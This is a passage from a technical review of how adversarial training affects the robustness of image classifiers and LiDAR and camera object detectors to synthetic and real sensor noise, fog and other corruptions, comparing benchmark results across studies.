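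*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* offers a way to compare such tests by classifying each degradation according to its visible effect and its origin, which can be the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, or data transfer. The scheme separates random sensor noise from the similar-looking specks that appear when a camera's bad-pixel correction fails. It assigns each simulation the cause it is meant to imitate, so the "sensor" label for ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is not evidence that the noise is realistic.

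The taxonomy also measures how strong each level of each corruption is, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A PSNR of P decibels corresponds to a typical error of 255 × 10^(−P/20) steps per colour value, which gives these approximate figures:

| Simulated noise | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C type | 19 steps | 41 steps | 75 steps |
| White noise, from a set for studying perceived image quality | 8 steps | 14 steps | 24 steps |
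| Damage to a camera's CMOS sensor | 18 steps | 37 steps | 49 steps |

The strongest white noise in the second row is weaker than level 2 noise of the ImageNet-C type. Impulse noise in the same image-quality set had no measurable effect at any level. It therefore means little to say that a detector withstands "level 3 noise" without naming the benchmark.

Even level 1 of the ImageNet-C type is more than ten times as strong as the noise in the daylight example above. A mid-grey pixel would be that noisy before denoising if it collected only about 14 electrons, given the same read noise and brightening. This can happen at night, when the camera amplifies a very weak signal, but good results at this level are little evidence of how well a model performs in ordinary daylight. On a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the noise would have an l2 length of about 190, which is even further outside any practical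 training radius than the 19.6 for mild noise.

### Noise and lost points in LiDAR

A LiDAR measures distance by timing a laser pulse's trip to an object and back. The pulse takes 200 nanoseconds to return from an object 30 metres away, and a timing error of 0.13 nanoseconds shifts the measured point by 2 centimetres. This range jitter moves points along the beam. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists strong sunlight, limited ranging accuracy and vibration as causes.

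Other faults remove LiDAR points or create false ones. Dark or transparent surfaces may return too little light to detect, and a puddle may reflect the pulse away from the sensor. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) lists dust, insects and bumpy roads among the causes of missing beams. The eight corruptions in *Robo3D* (2023), another LiDAR benchmark, include incomplete echoes, wet ground and a change of sensor.

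| Error | Physical cause | Usual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Range jitter | Timing errors, vibration, strong light | Random noise on the points' coordinates |
| Dropped points | Dark or transparent surfaces, puddles | Deleting points at random or in one region |
| Missing beams | Failed lasers, dust, insects | Deleting whole layers of points |
| Crosstalk | Pulses from other LiDARs nearby | Strong Gaussian noise on a few points |
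| Snow | Flakes that block or reflect pulses | A physical model of light scattering |

Losing a few LiDAR points can matter more than small shifts in their positions. Suppose a LiDAR has 32 beams spread evenly over 40 degrees and fires every 0.2 degrees as it turns. At 40 metres the beams are 90 centimetres apart, so a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide produces about seven points, on two beams. Losing one beam removes about half of them. The norms used in adversarial training do not measure missing points, because they compare inputs with the same number of values. Resistance to small shifts therefore does not guarantee resistance to missing points.

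The effect on detectors varies widely with the type of corruption. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors, all trained on clean data, on KITTI scenes with 25 simulated corruptions. Gaussian range noise lowered the average precision for cars by a mean of 9.7 percentage points, from 1.7 at the weakest level to 19.7 at the strongest. Deleting random LiDAR points reduced it by only 0.7 percentage points, deleting whole layers by 3.2, and snow by 45.6. Dong and colleagues also found that most LiDAR sensor faults had little effect on detectors tested on KITTI-C, which they attribute mainly to the real training data containing such faults.

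Li and colleagues tested the realism of their simulated weather. They trained one classifier to recognise real snow and another to recognise real fog, then applied them to clean and simulated scans. The classifiers were 97% and 93% accurate. In the classifiers' learned features, simulated snow was also much closer to real snow (a distance of 0.055) than to clean data (0.145). This is fairly good evidence, although a classifier can recognise snow from a few obvious cues even if the rest of the simulation is wrong. For range noise and lost points, the researchers relied on the wide use of such simulations in earlier studies.

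Simulated rain can give misleading results. It lowered the detectors' scores by about 27 points at both the weakest and the strongest level. Li and colleagues suggest the simulated drops were too sparse to matter, and the fixed loss came from the many KITTI points with a recorded brightness of zero. In Dong and colleagues' tests, simulated rain cut the precision of one LiDAR detector, PointPillars, from 78.4 to 36.2 on KITTI-C but left it unchanged at 27.7 on nuScenes-C. They think the detectors trained on nuScenes are less affected because that dataset contains real rain.

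Researchers also train on these simulations. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs every clean scan with one that has simulated noise, changed point density, rain or snow, always at severity level 4 of 5. If a detector trained this way is then tested on similar simulations, the results can't show how well it would handle a real sensor's faults.

### Do synthetic scores predict real ones?

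Synthetic tests could still be useful if models that do well on them also do well in real conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes in good conditions. The researchers measured each model's average IoU over all classes, first on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3, then on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

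| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A model's worst score on any single corruption predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean score across corruptions did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition, and that researchers don't need to collect real images for such tests.

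That conclusion goes too far for sensor noise, because ACDC tests weather and darkness, and none of the reported pairs compares synthetic noise with real noise. Night images contain more sensor noise, but they also contain headlight glare and deep shadow. The "brightness" corruption makes images brighter, so its weak correlation with night scenes is unsurprising. But synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, which suggests that the correlations partly reflect how good each model is in general rather than how closely the simulation resembles the real condition.

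A correlation across models also does not show that an intervention's gains on synthetic noise carry over to real conditions. Scores on the two kinds of test will correlate if larger networks do better on both. Adversarial training could still raise a network's score in synthetic noise while leaving its score on real night scenes unchanged or lowering it. To show that the gains carry over, researchers would need to train the same network with and without the intervention and test both versions in real conditions.

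Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already tried to separate robustness from general quality. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. For each natural change in the data, they used models without special robustness training to work out β, the accuracy to expect on the changed data from a given accuracy on the standard test set. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds that expectation:

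$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{changed}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

They then compared synthetic scores with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. No single synthetic test consistently predicted robustness to natural changes, although some did better than others.

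One of their tests is more relevant to noise. It takes a frame from a video and scores a classifier on its worst answer among the neighbouring frames, which look nearly identical to a person. On two such test sets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. But adversarial training had lowered their general accuracy so much that they usually still did worse than ordinary models. Their accuracy on the worst frames was an average of 8.5 points lower on one set and 0.7 lower on the other than that of the same kind of network without adversarial training. The adversarially trained models were more consistent between similar images, as the claim predicts, but did not make fewer errors.

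Other studies have had mixed results. Taori and colleagues report that Djolonga and colleagues reached similar conclusions with 40 models. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on synthetically altered images helped with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. On the same set, Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Adversarial training can therefore help with some natural changes, but neither new photographs nor artistic renditions test sensor noise. Agnihotri and colleagues' results look more favourable to synthetic tests, partly because the researchers correlated raw scores without removing the effect of the models' general quality.

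### Errors from a clean signal

Some errors that occur without an attacker have nothing to do with noise. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an example in stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two images taken side by side. The system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted, in pixels. The distance is

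$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 25 pixels and place the object at 12 metres.

Sara Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, part of the car appeared close enough to trigger automatic braking. Rampazzi pointed out that such errors can also happen naturally, for instance with a striped fence. A better sensor would not prevent them, because the image is accurate but ambiguous. To fix the problem, the team changed how the software handles repeated patterns. Such a defence could reduce errors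 with or without an attacker, but that would not be evidence that it also helps with noise.

### Tests with real raw images

Few studies test detectors on real raw sensor data. Pais and colleagues did so with AODRaw, a collection of raw photographs from a Sony A7M3, which is a consumer camera rather than an automotive one. Their detector was trained on raw images from the same collection. On the real photographs, its mAP for people stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 at every light level, from 3 electrons per pixel to more than 30,000.

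To separate the effects of darkness and noise, the researchers made dimmer copies of bright photographs by simulating fewer photons. With the camera's gain unchanged, mAP fell from 0.30 in good light to 0.10 at 14 electrons per pixel and to zero at 3. When they raised the gain to keep the image equally bright, mAP was still 0.26 at 14 electrons and 0.20 at 3. Both versions had the same photon noise relative to the signal, so most of the loss at 14 electrons came from darkness rather than noise. If a test darkens an image and adds noise at the same time, readers can easily attribute the loss to the wrong one.

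Pais and colleagues also compared their synthetic noise with real noise. They dimmed well-lit photographs to match real low-light ones and paired people of similar size, in three runs of 500 pairs each. The detector's mAP was 0.30 on the real photographs, 0.31 on dimmed copies with realistic noise and 0.33 on evenly dimmed copies without the added noise. Scores varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between runs, and by this measure they found only the copies with realistic noise statistically indistinguishable from the real photographs. The physical noise model therefore gave a more accurate estimate of low-light performance, although similar averages don't show that the detector missed the same people.

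Pais and colleagues note that labelled raw datasets are scarce and small, with two of the best known containing thousands of images, compared with a million in ImageNet. Tests of adversarially trained detectors on real raw noise are even harder to find.

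## What does adversarial training do to image classifiers in noise?

Adversarial training can remove more than half of a classifier's errors in synthetic noise on small images, but its average benefit across noise and other corruptions on larger photographs has been less than one percentage point. Early results conflicted on whether the method helps, partly because studies used different perturbation radii and averaged results for noise with those for corruptions such as fog, where adversarial training increases errors.

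### Gains in noise and losses in fog

Ford and colleagues compared several networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to the CIFAR-10 test images. One network had ordinary training. Another was the public network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. A third had trained on Gaussian noise, with a σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.1 for each image. The table gives the percentage of images that each classified correctly, averaged over the five levels of severity:

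| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Average of all, without Gaussian noise | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

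In shot noise, adversarial training cut the error rate from 40.7% to 17.2%, but in fog it nearly tripled the rate, from 9.6% to 27.3%. The losses in fog and low contrast grew with severity. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% at the lowest contrast. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about eight points even on the mildest versions of both corruptions, so part of the loss probably comes from the network's lower accuracy on images of any kind. Gaussian noise training reduced accuracy even more at the lowest contrast, to 19.4%.

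Ford and colleagues tested gradient-hiding defences in Gaussian noise and found no improvement. These defences included reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, displacing pixels, smoothing, denoising, and random resizing and padding. This fits the claim, since defences that failed to reduce adversarial sensitivity also failed to reduce errors in noise.

The researchers recommend testing new defences in noise, partly because the test needs only random samples. But a bad result in noise doesn't prove that a defence is worthless against attacks, as the adversarially trained MNIST network shows.

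### The effect of the radius

Other researchers saw no benefit. According to Kireev and colleagues, Rusak and colleagues (2020) found that public, adversarially trained ImageNet models did no better on ImageNet-C than ordinary ones. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used published models without adjusting the perturbation radius. They therefore trained the same small network, ResNet-18, at a range of radii and tested each version on CIFAR-10-C.

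Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of about 74.5%. Adversarial training at the usual l-infinity radius of 8/255 gave 73.8%, consistent with the sceptics' view, but at 1/255 it gave 82.7%. The best l2 radius, 0.1, gave 83.4%. Kireev and colleagues attribute the pattern to a trade-off in which a larger radius makes the network more resistant but lowers its accuracy on clean data, and at some point the lost accuracy outweighs the added resistance.

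Their results for individual corruptions show that this average is a poor guide to noise. In the next table, the second column is the mean of their figures for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise:

| l2 radius in training | Three noise types | Fog | Contrast | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 52.9 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 63.0 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| 0.1 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
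| 0.2 | 83.4 | 71.5 | 59.3 | 82.9 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| 1.0 | 77.7 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 73.7 |

A network adversarially trained at a radius of 1.0 does slightly worse on average over all corruptions than one trained ordinarily, but it makes less than half as many errors in noise. Radii of 0.2 to 0.5 work best for noise, with 0.5 best only for impulse noise. The small radius that Kireev and colleagues recommend is a compromise between noise, where a larger radius would help, and fog and contrast, where every increase makes performance worse.

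Kireev and colleagues measured an average l2 length of 2.19 for the mildest Gaussian noise in these tests and 5.34 for the strongest, which is 22 to 53 times the training radius of 0.1. The gain therefore can't come from noise falling inside the radius, but it follows from the geometric argument for nearly flat boundaries.

Clean accuracy also falls less at small radii. It fell from 95.1% to 93.3% at an l-infinity radius of 1/255, and to 93.6% at an l2 radius of 0.1. These losses are modest, although the second still raised the error rate on clean data from 4.9% to 6.4%. The loss is much larger at 8/255. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, trained ResNet-18 at that radius, and its clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 57.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100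 classes. Their method, which learns a reference point for each class from clean images only, recovered less than two points of the lost accuracy on either dataset.

The best training radius for handling corruptions differs from the best one for resisting attacks. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained networks at l-infinity radii up to 12/255. Networks best withstood attacks of a given size when trained at a somewhat larger radius. For example, the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 did best against attacks of 4/255, but the one trained at 2/255 did best on CIFAR-10-C. An engineer who picks the most attack-resistant network will therefore probably get one that handles corruptions less well than a network trained at a smaller radius.

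Their results also help to explain why researchers disagreed about 8/255. All the figures below are average accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, though Ford and colleagues averaged over a slightly different set of corruptions:

| Study and network | Ordinary training | Best small l-infinity radius | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, Wide ResNet | 76.3 | – | 80.9 |
| Kireev and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
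| Sridhar and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 66.0 | 82.0 | 75.5 |
| Sridhar and colleagues, Wide ResNet | 58.5 | 84.0 | 76.7 |

Scores vary by almost 18 points for ordinary training and by about seven for training at the usual radius, 8/255. Whether 8/255 seems to help therefore depends heavily on how well the ordinary network scored. The advantage of a small radius over 8/255 is more consistent, at six to nine points in the three cases that allow a comparison.

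### Larger images and pretrained networks

The gain nearly disappears on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues repeated their experiment on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes, using images of 224 by 224 pixels. Ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy on the corrupted images. Adversarial training gave 47.7% with the best l-infinity radius and 48.4% with the best l2 radius. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (86.6%, 86.5% and 86.3%, respectively). On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one related method had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three random seeds. If ImageNet-100 results vary about as much, the l2 gain is probably real, but the l-infinity gain could be chance.

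The l2 gain on ImageNet-100 also comes entirely from the more severe corruptions:

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.9 | 58.7 | 47.3 | 35.2 | 25.4 |
| l2 adversarial training | 70.1 | 58.3 | 47.8 | 37.0 | 27.9 |

This matters for vehicles because even level 1 noise is far stronger than a camera's noise in daylight. However, the figures combine noise with the other corruptions. In a separate test with mild Gaussian noise, the l2-trained network's average loss on ImageNet-100 was slightly lower than the ordinary network's.

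It is unclear why the gain is so much smaller than on CIFAR-10. Compression may be one factor, since the images in ImageNet-C are JPEGs and those in CIFAR-10-C are uncompressed. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.4 and tested it on both freshly generated noisy images and the published JPEGs. Noise training raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% on the fresh images, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the JPEGs. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate on the fresh images and 10% on the JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference between them.

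That experiment tested noise training. Ford and colleagues could not run the equivalent for adversarial training because they knew of no robust public ImageNet model. But a camera also processes its images after the noise arises, so with either training method, a large gain on freshly generated noise may shrink on camera images.

Network size seems to matter less than image size. Kireev and colleagues also tested a Wide ResNet, which is much larger than ResNet-18, and raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 75.6% to 84.8% with l-infinity training and to 85.5% with l2 training. These gains are slightly larger than those on ResNet-18. The small-radius finding has therefore held on CIFAR-10 for two network sizes and in two independent studies.

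Evidence on pretrained networks is less direct. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) started with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained to classify ImageNet images. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 images with one of three levels of Gaussian noise or one of three levels of blur. Each copy improved on the kind of corruption it had trained on, with no clear benefit or harm on the other kind and almost no change on clean images. Despite the title, the perturbations were random noise and blur rather than adversarial attacks, so the study doesn't test the small-radius finding. It does suggest that brief fine-tuning on noisy images can improve a pretrained network's accuracy in noise with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

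*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of large pretrained vision models, cites work in which adversarial training made networks worse on some datasets that differ from the training data. Kireev and colleagues found little such effect at small perturbation radii. Their ordinary and l2-trained networks both scored 33.2% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, accuracy was 5.9% with ordinary training and 5.5% with l2 training.

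### Confidence in noise

A detector reports only the objects whose confidence scores are above a threshold, so it matters whether a network's confidence is still accurate in noise. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Evaluators sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, a bin with 90% average confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points.

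On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced calibration error from 16.6% to 10.8% with the l-infinity norm and 10.5% with l2. All their CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident, which is commonly corrected by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on clean images. After this correction, the error was 11.3% with ordinary training and 5.8% with l2 training, so adversarial training provided a benefit beyond that of the correction alone. On clean images, adversarial training made calibration slightly worse, with an error of 3.7% compared with 2.9%.

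The improvement did not carry over to ImageNet-100. The l2 version reduced the error on corrupted images only from 10.0% to 9.4%, and after the correction it was no better than ordinary training (6.5% versus 6.4%). The l-infinity version increased the error to 12.4%. Kireev and colleagues write that all their adversarial training methods improved calibration significantly, but these figures support that claim only for CIFAR-10.

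A classifier can become better calibrated without making fewer errors. For example, one that always gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. This is partly why calibration kept improving at large radii while accuracy fell.

### Comparison with Gaussian noise training

Kireev and colleagues also compared adversarial training with Gaussian noise training and several related methods on CIFAR-10, choosing the best setting for each. The noise column is again the mean for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise:

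| Training | Clean data | Three noise types | Fog | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 52.9 | 88.5 | 74.6 |
| Gradient regularization | 93.4 | 69.6 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5 | 84.6 | 71.5 | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 89.8 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| l2 adversarial | 93.6 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 83.4 |
| AdvProp | 94.7 | 76.9 | 88.2 | 82.9 |
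| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 84.1 |

Adding noise to every image gave a worse average than l2 adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to σ-overfitting, in which the network adapts to one particular strength of noise. At σ = 0.05, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image almost always has a length close to 2.77, so the network trains only on images at about that distance from the originals. The training objective doesn't control the loss at other distances. Adversarial training instead minimises the worst loss within a small ball that includes the clean image.

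To check this, the researchers measured the average loss on 1,000 test images as they increased the noise strength σ from 0 to 0.1. The network trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image had its lowest loss just below σ = 0.05, with higher loss in both lighter and heavier noise. The adversarially trained network's loss had no such dip.

Leaving half of each training batch clean is a simple remedy. It raised the average from 80.5% to 85.0%, above l2 adversarial training, and also improved clean accuracy. The benefit was larger on ImageNet-100, where adding noise to every image gave 46.7% accuracy on corrupted images, below ordinary training, even at the smallest σ tested. Adding noise to half the images gave 55.2%, a gain of 7.7 points over ordinary training, compared with 0.9 for l2 adversarial training, though clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%.

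Mixing in clean images did not fully solve the problem. On ImageNet-100, the half-noise network's loss at σ = 0.2 was about 1.6 times its loss in much heavier noise, at σ = 0.45. A camera's noise varies with light and gain, so a vehicle's network would need training at many noise strengths. Ford and colleagues' method provides this by drawing a new σ for each image.

Kireev and colleagues do not consider Gaussian noise training a fair competitor, because their benchmark is meant to test corruptions that the network has not met in training, and Gaussian noise is one of its 15 corruptions. This objection matters less for a vehicle. Engineers know in advance that the sensor will produce noise and can measure how much, so they have no reason to avoid training on it. Adding Gaussian noise to half the training images gives a 10.2% error rate in the three noise types, compared with 18.4% for l2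 adversarial training. It also does slightly better in fog. Adversarial training has the advantage mainly when the form of the noise is unknown.

Training on noisy images also leaves many errors. Ford and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15 and tested it at the same noise level. It classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images.

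The other rows help to identify what makes adversarial training work. For a very small radius,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2$$

so adversarial training should have nearly the same effect as gradient regularization, which adds a penalty for a steep loss around each training image. In practice the penalty achieved less than half of the average gain and somewhat more than half of the gain in noise. A flatter loss right around the clean image is thus only part of the explanation.

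Kireev and colleagues' method, RLAT, perturbs the network's internal activations as well as the image. It is based on a perceptual distance, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a network and tracks visible damage better than the l2 norm for most corruptions other than noise. Finding the worst image within a given perceptual distance takes a lot of computation. RLAT avoids this search by perturbing several layers directly, each within its own limit, without requiring that any real image could produce those activations. Training with RLAT on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for l2 adversarial training and 0.8 for ordinary training. RLAT reduced the error rate in noise to 15.2%, from 18.4% with l2 training, but on ImageNet-100 it added only 0.4 points to the average.

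RLAT also combined well with other training methods. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, scored 86.6% by itself on CIFAR-10-C and 88.5% with RLAT. On ImageNet-100, the combination raised accuracy on corrupted images from 52.3% to 54.8%. Adversarial training may therefore be more useful as an addition to other methods than as a replacement for them.

### Why fog and contrast get worse

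The size of a corruption does not explain how much adversarial training changes accuracy on it. Fog and brightening change CIFAR-10 images by similar l2 distances, roughly 2 to 13, but l2 adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 lowered accuracy by 11 points in fog and 1.3 points on brightened images.

One explanation, associated with Yin and colleagues (2019), is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail. An image is a sum of patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry large areas of light and shade, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, while noise that is independent from pixel to pixel is equally strong at all frequencies, so it overwhelms fine detail first. A network that relies less on fine detail should therefore do better in noise. It should also do better when blur or compression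 removes the detail, but worse in fog, which changes the broad pattern of light and shade.

Kireev and colleagues' results mostly fit this account. Adversarial training at an l2 radius of 0.1 raised accuracy from 56.6% to 77.2% on glass blur, from 76.7% to 89.9% on pixelated images and from 79.3% to 90.2% on JPEG compression. Brightening fits less well, since a uniform change in brightness has the lowest possible frequency yet did little damage.

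Another explanation covers that case. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel value x towards the image's mean m:

$$x' = m + c\,(x-m), \qquad 0<c<1$$

Suppose the edge of a coat differs from the background by 40 colour steps. With c = 0.15, the difference shrinks to 6 steps. A network trained at a radius of 8/255 has learned to give the same answer when any pixel changes by up to 8 steps, so it may ignore the edge as well as the attacks. Brightening keeps the difference at 40 steps unless values reach the maximum, which would explain why it does little harm. Fog also lowers contrast. Accuracy on low-contrast images falls steadily as the radius grows, which fits this explanation, but neither Ford nor Kireev tested it separately.

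The loss in fog is avoidable. AdvProp, one of the methods compared above, trains on both clean and adversarial images but keeps separate normalisation statistics for each, and uses only the clean-image statistics after training. Its accuracy in fog was 88.2%, almost the same as with ordinary training, and it kept most of the gain in noise. At low contrast it still lost about eight points.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, doubt that findings about attacks apply directly to natural corruptions because, they argue, attacks add local, pixel-level noise, while corruptions such as fog change the image's global structure. This is a good reason not to expect adversarial training to help in fog, but a weaker reason to doubt that it helps with sensor noise, which is closer to an attack in this respect. They also measured how much each internal feature of a pretrained ResNet-18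 changed relative to the change in the image, and found that the share of stable features shrank from the early layers to the deep ones in both Gaussian noise and fog.

Both explanations give reason for caution in applying these results to cameras. Real camera noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so more of it lies at low frequencies, where the frequency explanation predicts a smaller benefit. Night images combine noise with low contrast, so adversarial training could help a network handle the noise but make it worse at handling the low contrast.

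### Reliance on misleading features

Adversarial training can also change which features a network uses. Suppose most pedestrians in a training set are on zebra crossings. A network could recognise them by their outline, which is always relevant, or by the stripes. The stripes are a spurious feature because they often appear with pedestrians but don't determine whether one is there. If an attack can erase the faint outline but not the bold stripes, adversarial training will make the network rely more on the stripes. The network may then miss a pedestrian who crosses elsewhere, even in a clean image.

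Moayeri and colleagues (2022) described such a trade-off, as Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, report. It arose with the l2 norm in general, but with the l-infinity norm only when the spurious feature had the larger scale. A linear classifier shows why the norm matters. Let w be its weights and y the correct label, either 1 or −1. The worst-case loss is then

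$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = L\big(y\,w\cdot x - \epsilon\,\|w\|_*\big)$$

For l2 attacks, ‖w‖* is the length of w, so spreading weight over many features, including spurious ones, reduces the penalty. For l-infinity attacks, it is the sum of the absolute weights, which favours concentrating weight on the features with the largest scale. This concentration is harmful if the largest feature is spurious and helpful if it is relevant.

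Wang and colleagues worked out when perturbations help and when they harm. In their model, each example has one relevant feature and one spurious one, both normally distributed around a mean that depends on the class. Two quantities determine the outcome. The first is ζ, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The second is how easily each feature separates the classes, measured by

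$$m = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where μ is the feature's mean for one class (the other class has −μ) and Σ is its covariance. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to compute perturbations, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and tested both on data in which the spurious feature was uninformative.

Both l2 and l-infinity perturbations lowered accuracy when the spurious feature agreed with the label very often and was easier to learn than the relevant feature. The l-infinity perturbations raised accuracy across a wide range of conditions when the agreement was moderate, and also under strong agreement if the relevant feature was easier to learn. The l2 perturbations brought no consistent gain. Experiments with synthetic data matched the theory, including when the researchers recomputed the perturbations at every training step, as real adversarial training does.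 However, the classifiers were linear, the data had only two dimensions, and none of the tests added sensor noise.

For driving, the theory implies that the effect depends on the training data. A dataset in which pedestrians appear almost only on crossings is riskier than one with varied scenes. The theory also implies that corruption benchmarks can hide this risk. CIFAR-10-C degrades the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so any link between an object and its background is the same as in the training set. If the background stays recognisable in noise, a network that relies on it more will score better, even if it would fail on the same object in an unusual place.

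## Does adversarial training reduce errors in camera object detectors?

Training on adversarial images has raised detectors' mAP on images with synthetic noise, by up to 4.4 points in the most careful study. That study used a variant designed for accuracy and did not test whether the detectors had become harder to attack. Ordinary adversarial training raised mAP less on corrupted images and lowered it on clean ones. mAP also does not measure whether a detector misses fewer pedestrians at the threshold it uses on the road. The most direct evidence on missed detections at a set threshold comes from a small test with stop signs.

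### From one label to many boxes

A detector's loss, unlike a classifier's, combines a class loss with a position loss. An attacker can raise either part, but a perturbation that raises one may lower the other.

A detector also has many chances to err in each frame. If noise gives it an independent 1% chance of missing each of five pedestrians, it misses at least one of them in 4.9% of frames. The detector also scores thousands of candidate boxes over road, walls and sky. If there are 10,000 such boxes and noise has a one-in-a-million chance of lifting each one above the threshold, about 1% of frames contain a false positive. An attacker, by contrast, only has to find the box whose score is easiest to change.

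A detector's confidence threshold determines how its errors divide between misses and false positives. *DetectorGuard* (2021) points out that a detector that reports every possible box misses nothing, but most of its boxes are wrong. Lowering the threshold moves the decision boundary away from real pedestrians and towards empty background, so it takes more noise to make the detector miss a pedestrian and less to make it report one that isn't there. Adversarial training can reduce both errors only if it widens the gap between the scores of objects and those of background. If it just shifts all the scores up or down, moving the threshold would have the same effect.

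Measured resistance to attacks also depends on the threshold. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), attacks on the detector YOLO11s succeeded 67.2% of the time at a threshold of 0.1 and 83.8% at 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 reversed the ranking of two other detectors. Attacks succeeded less often on GDINO-Tiny than on YOLO-World at 0.1 (4.5% versus 11.1%), but much more often at 0.4 (81.2% versus 23.1%).

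### Det-AdvProp

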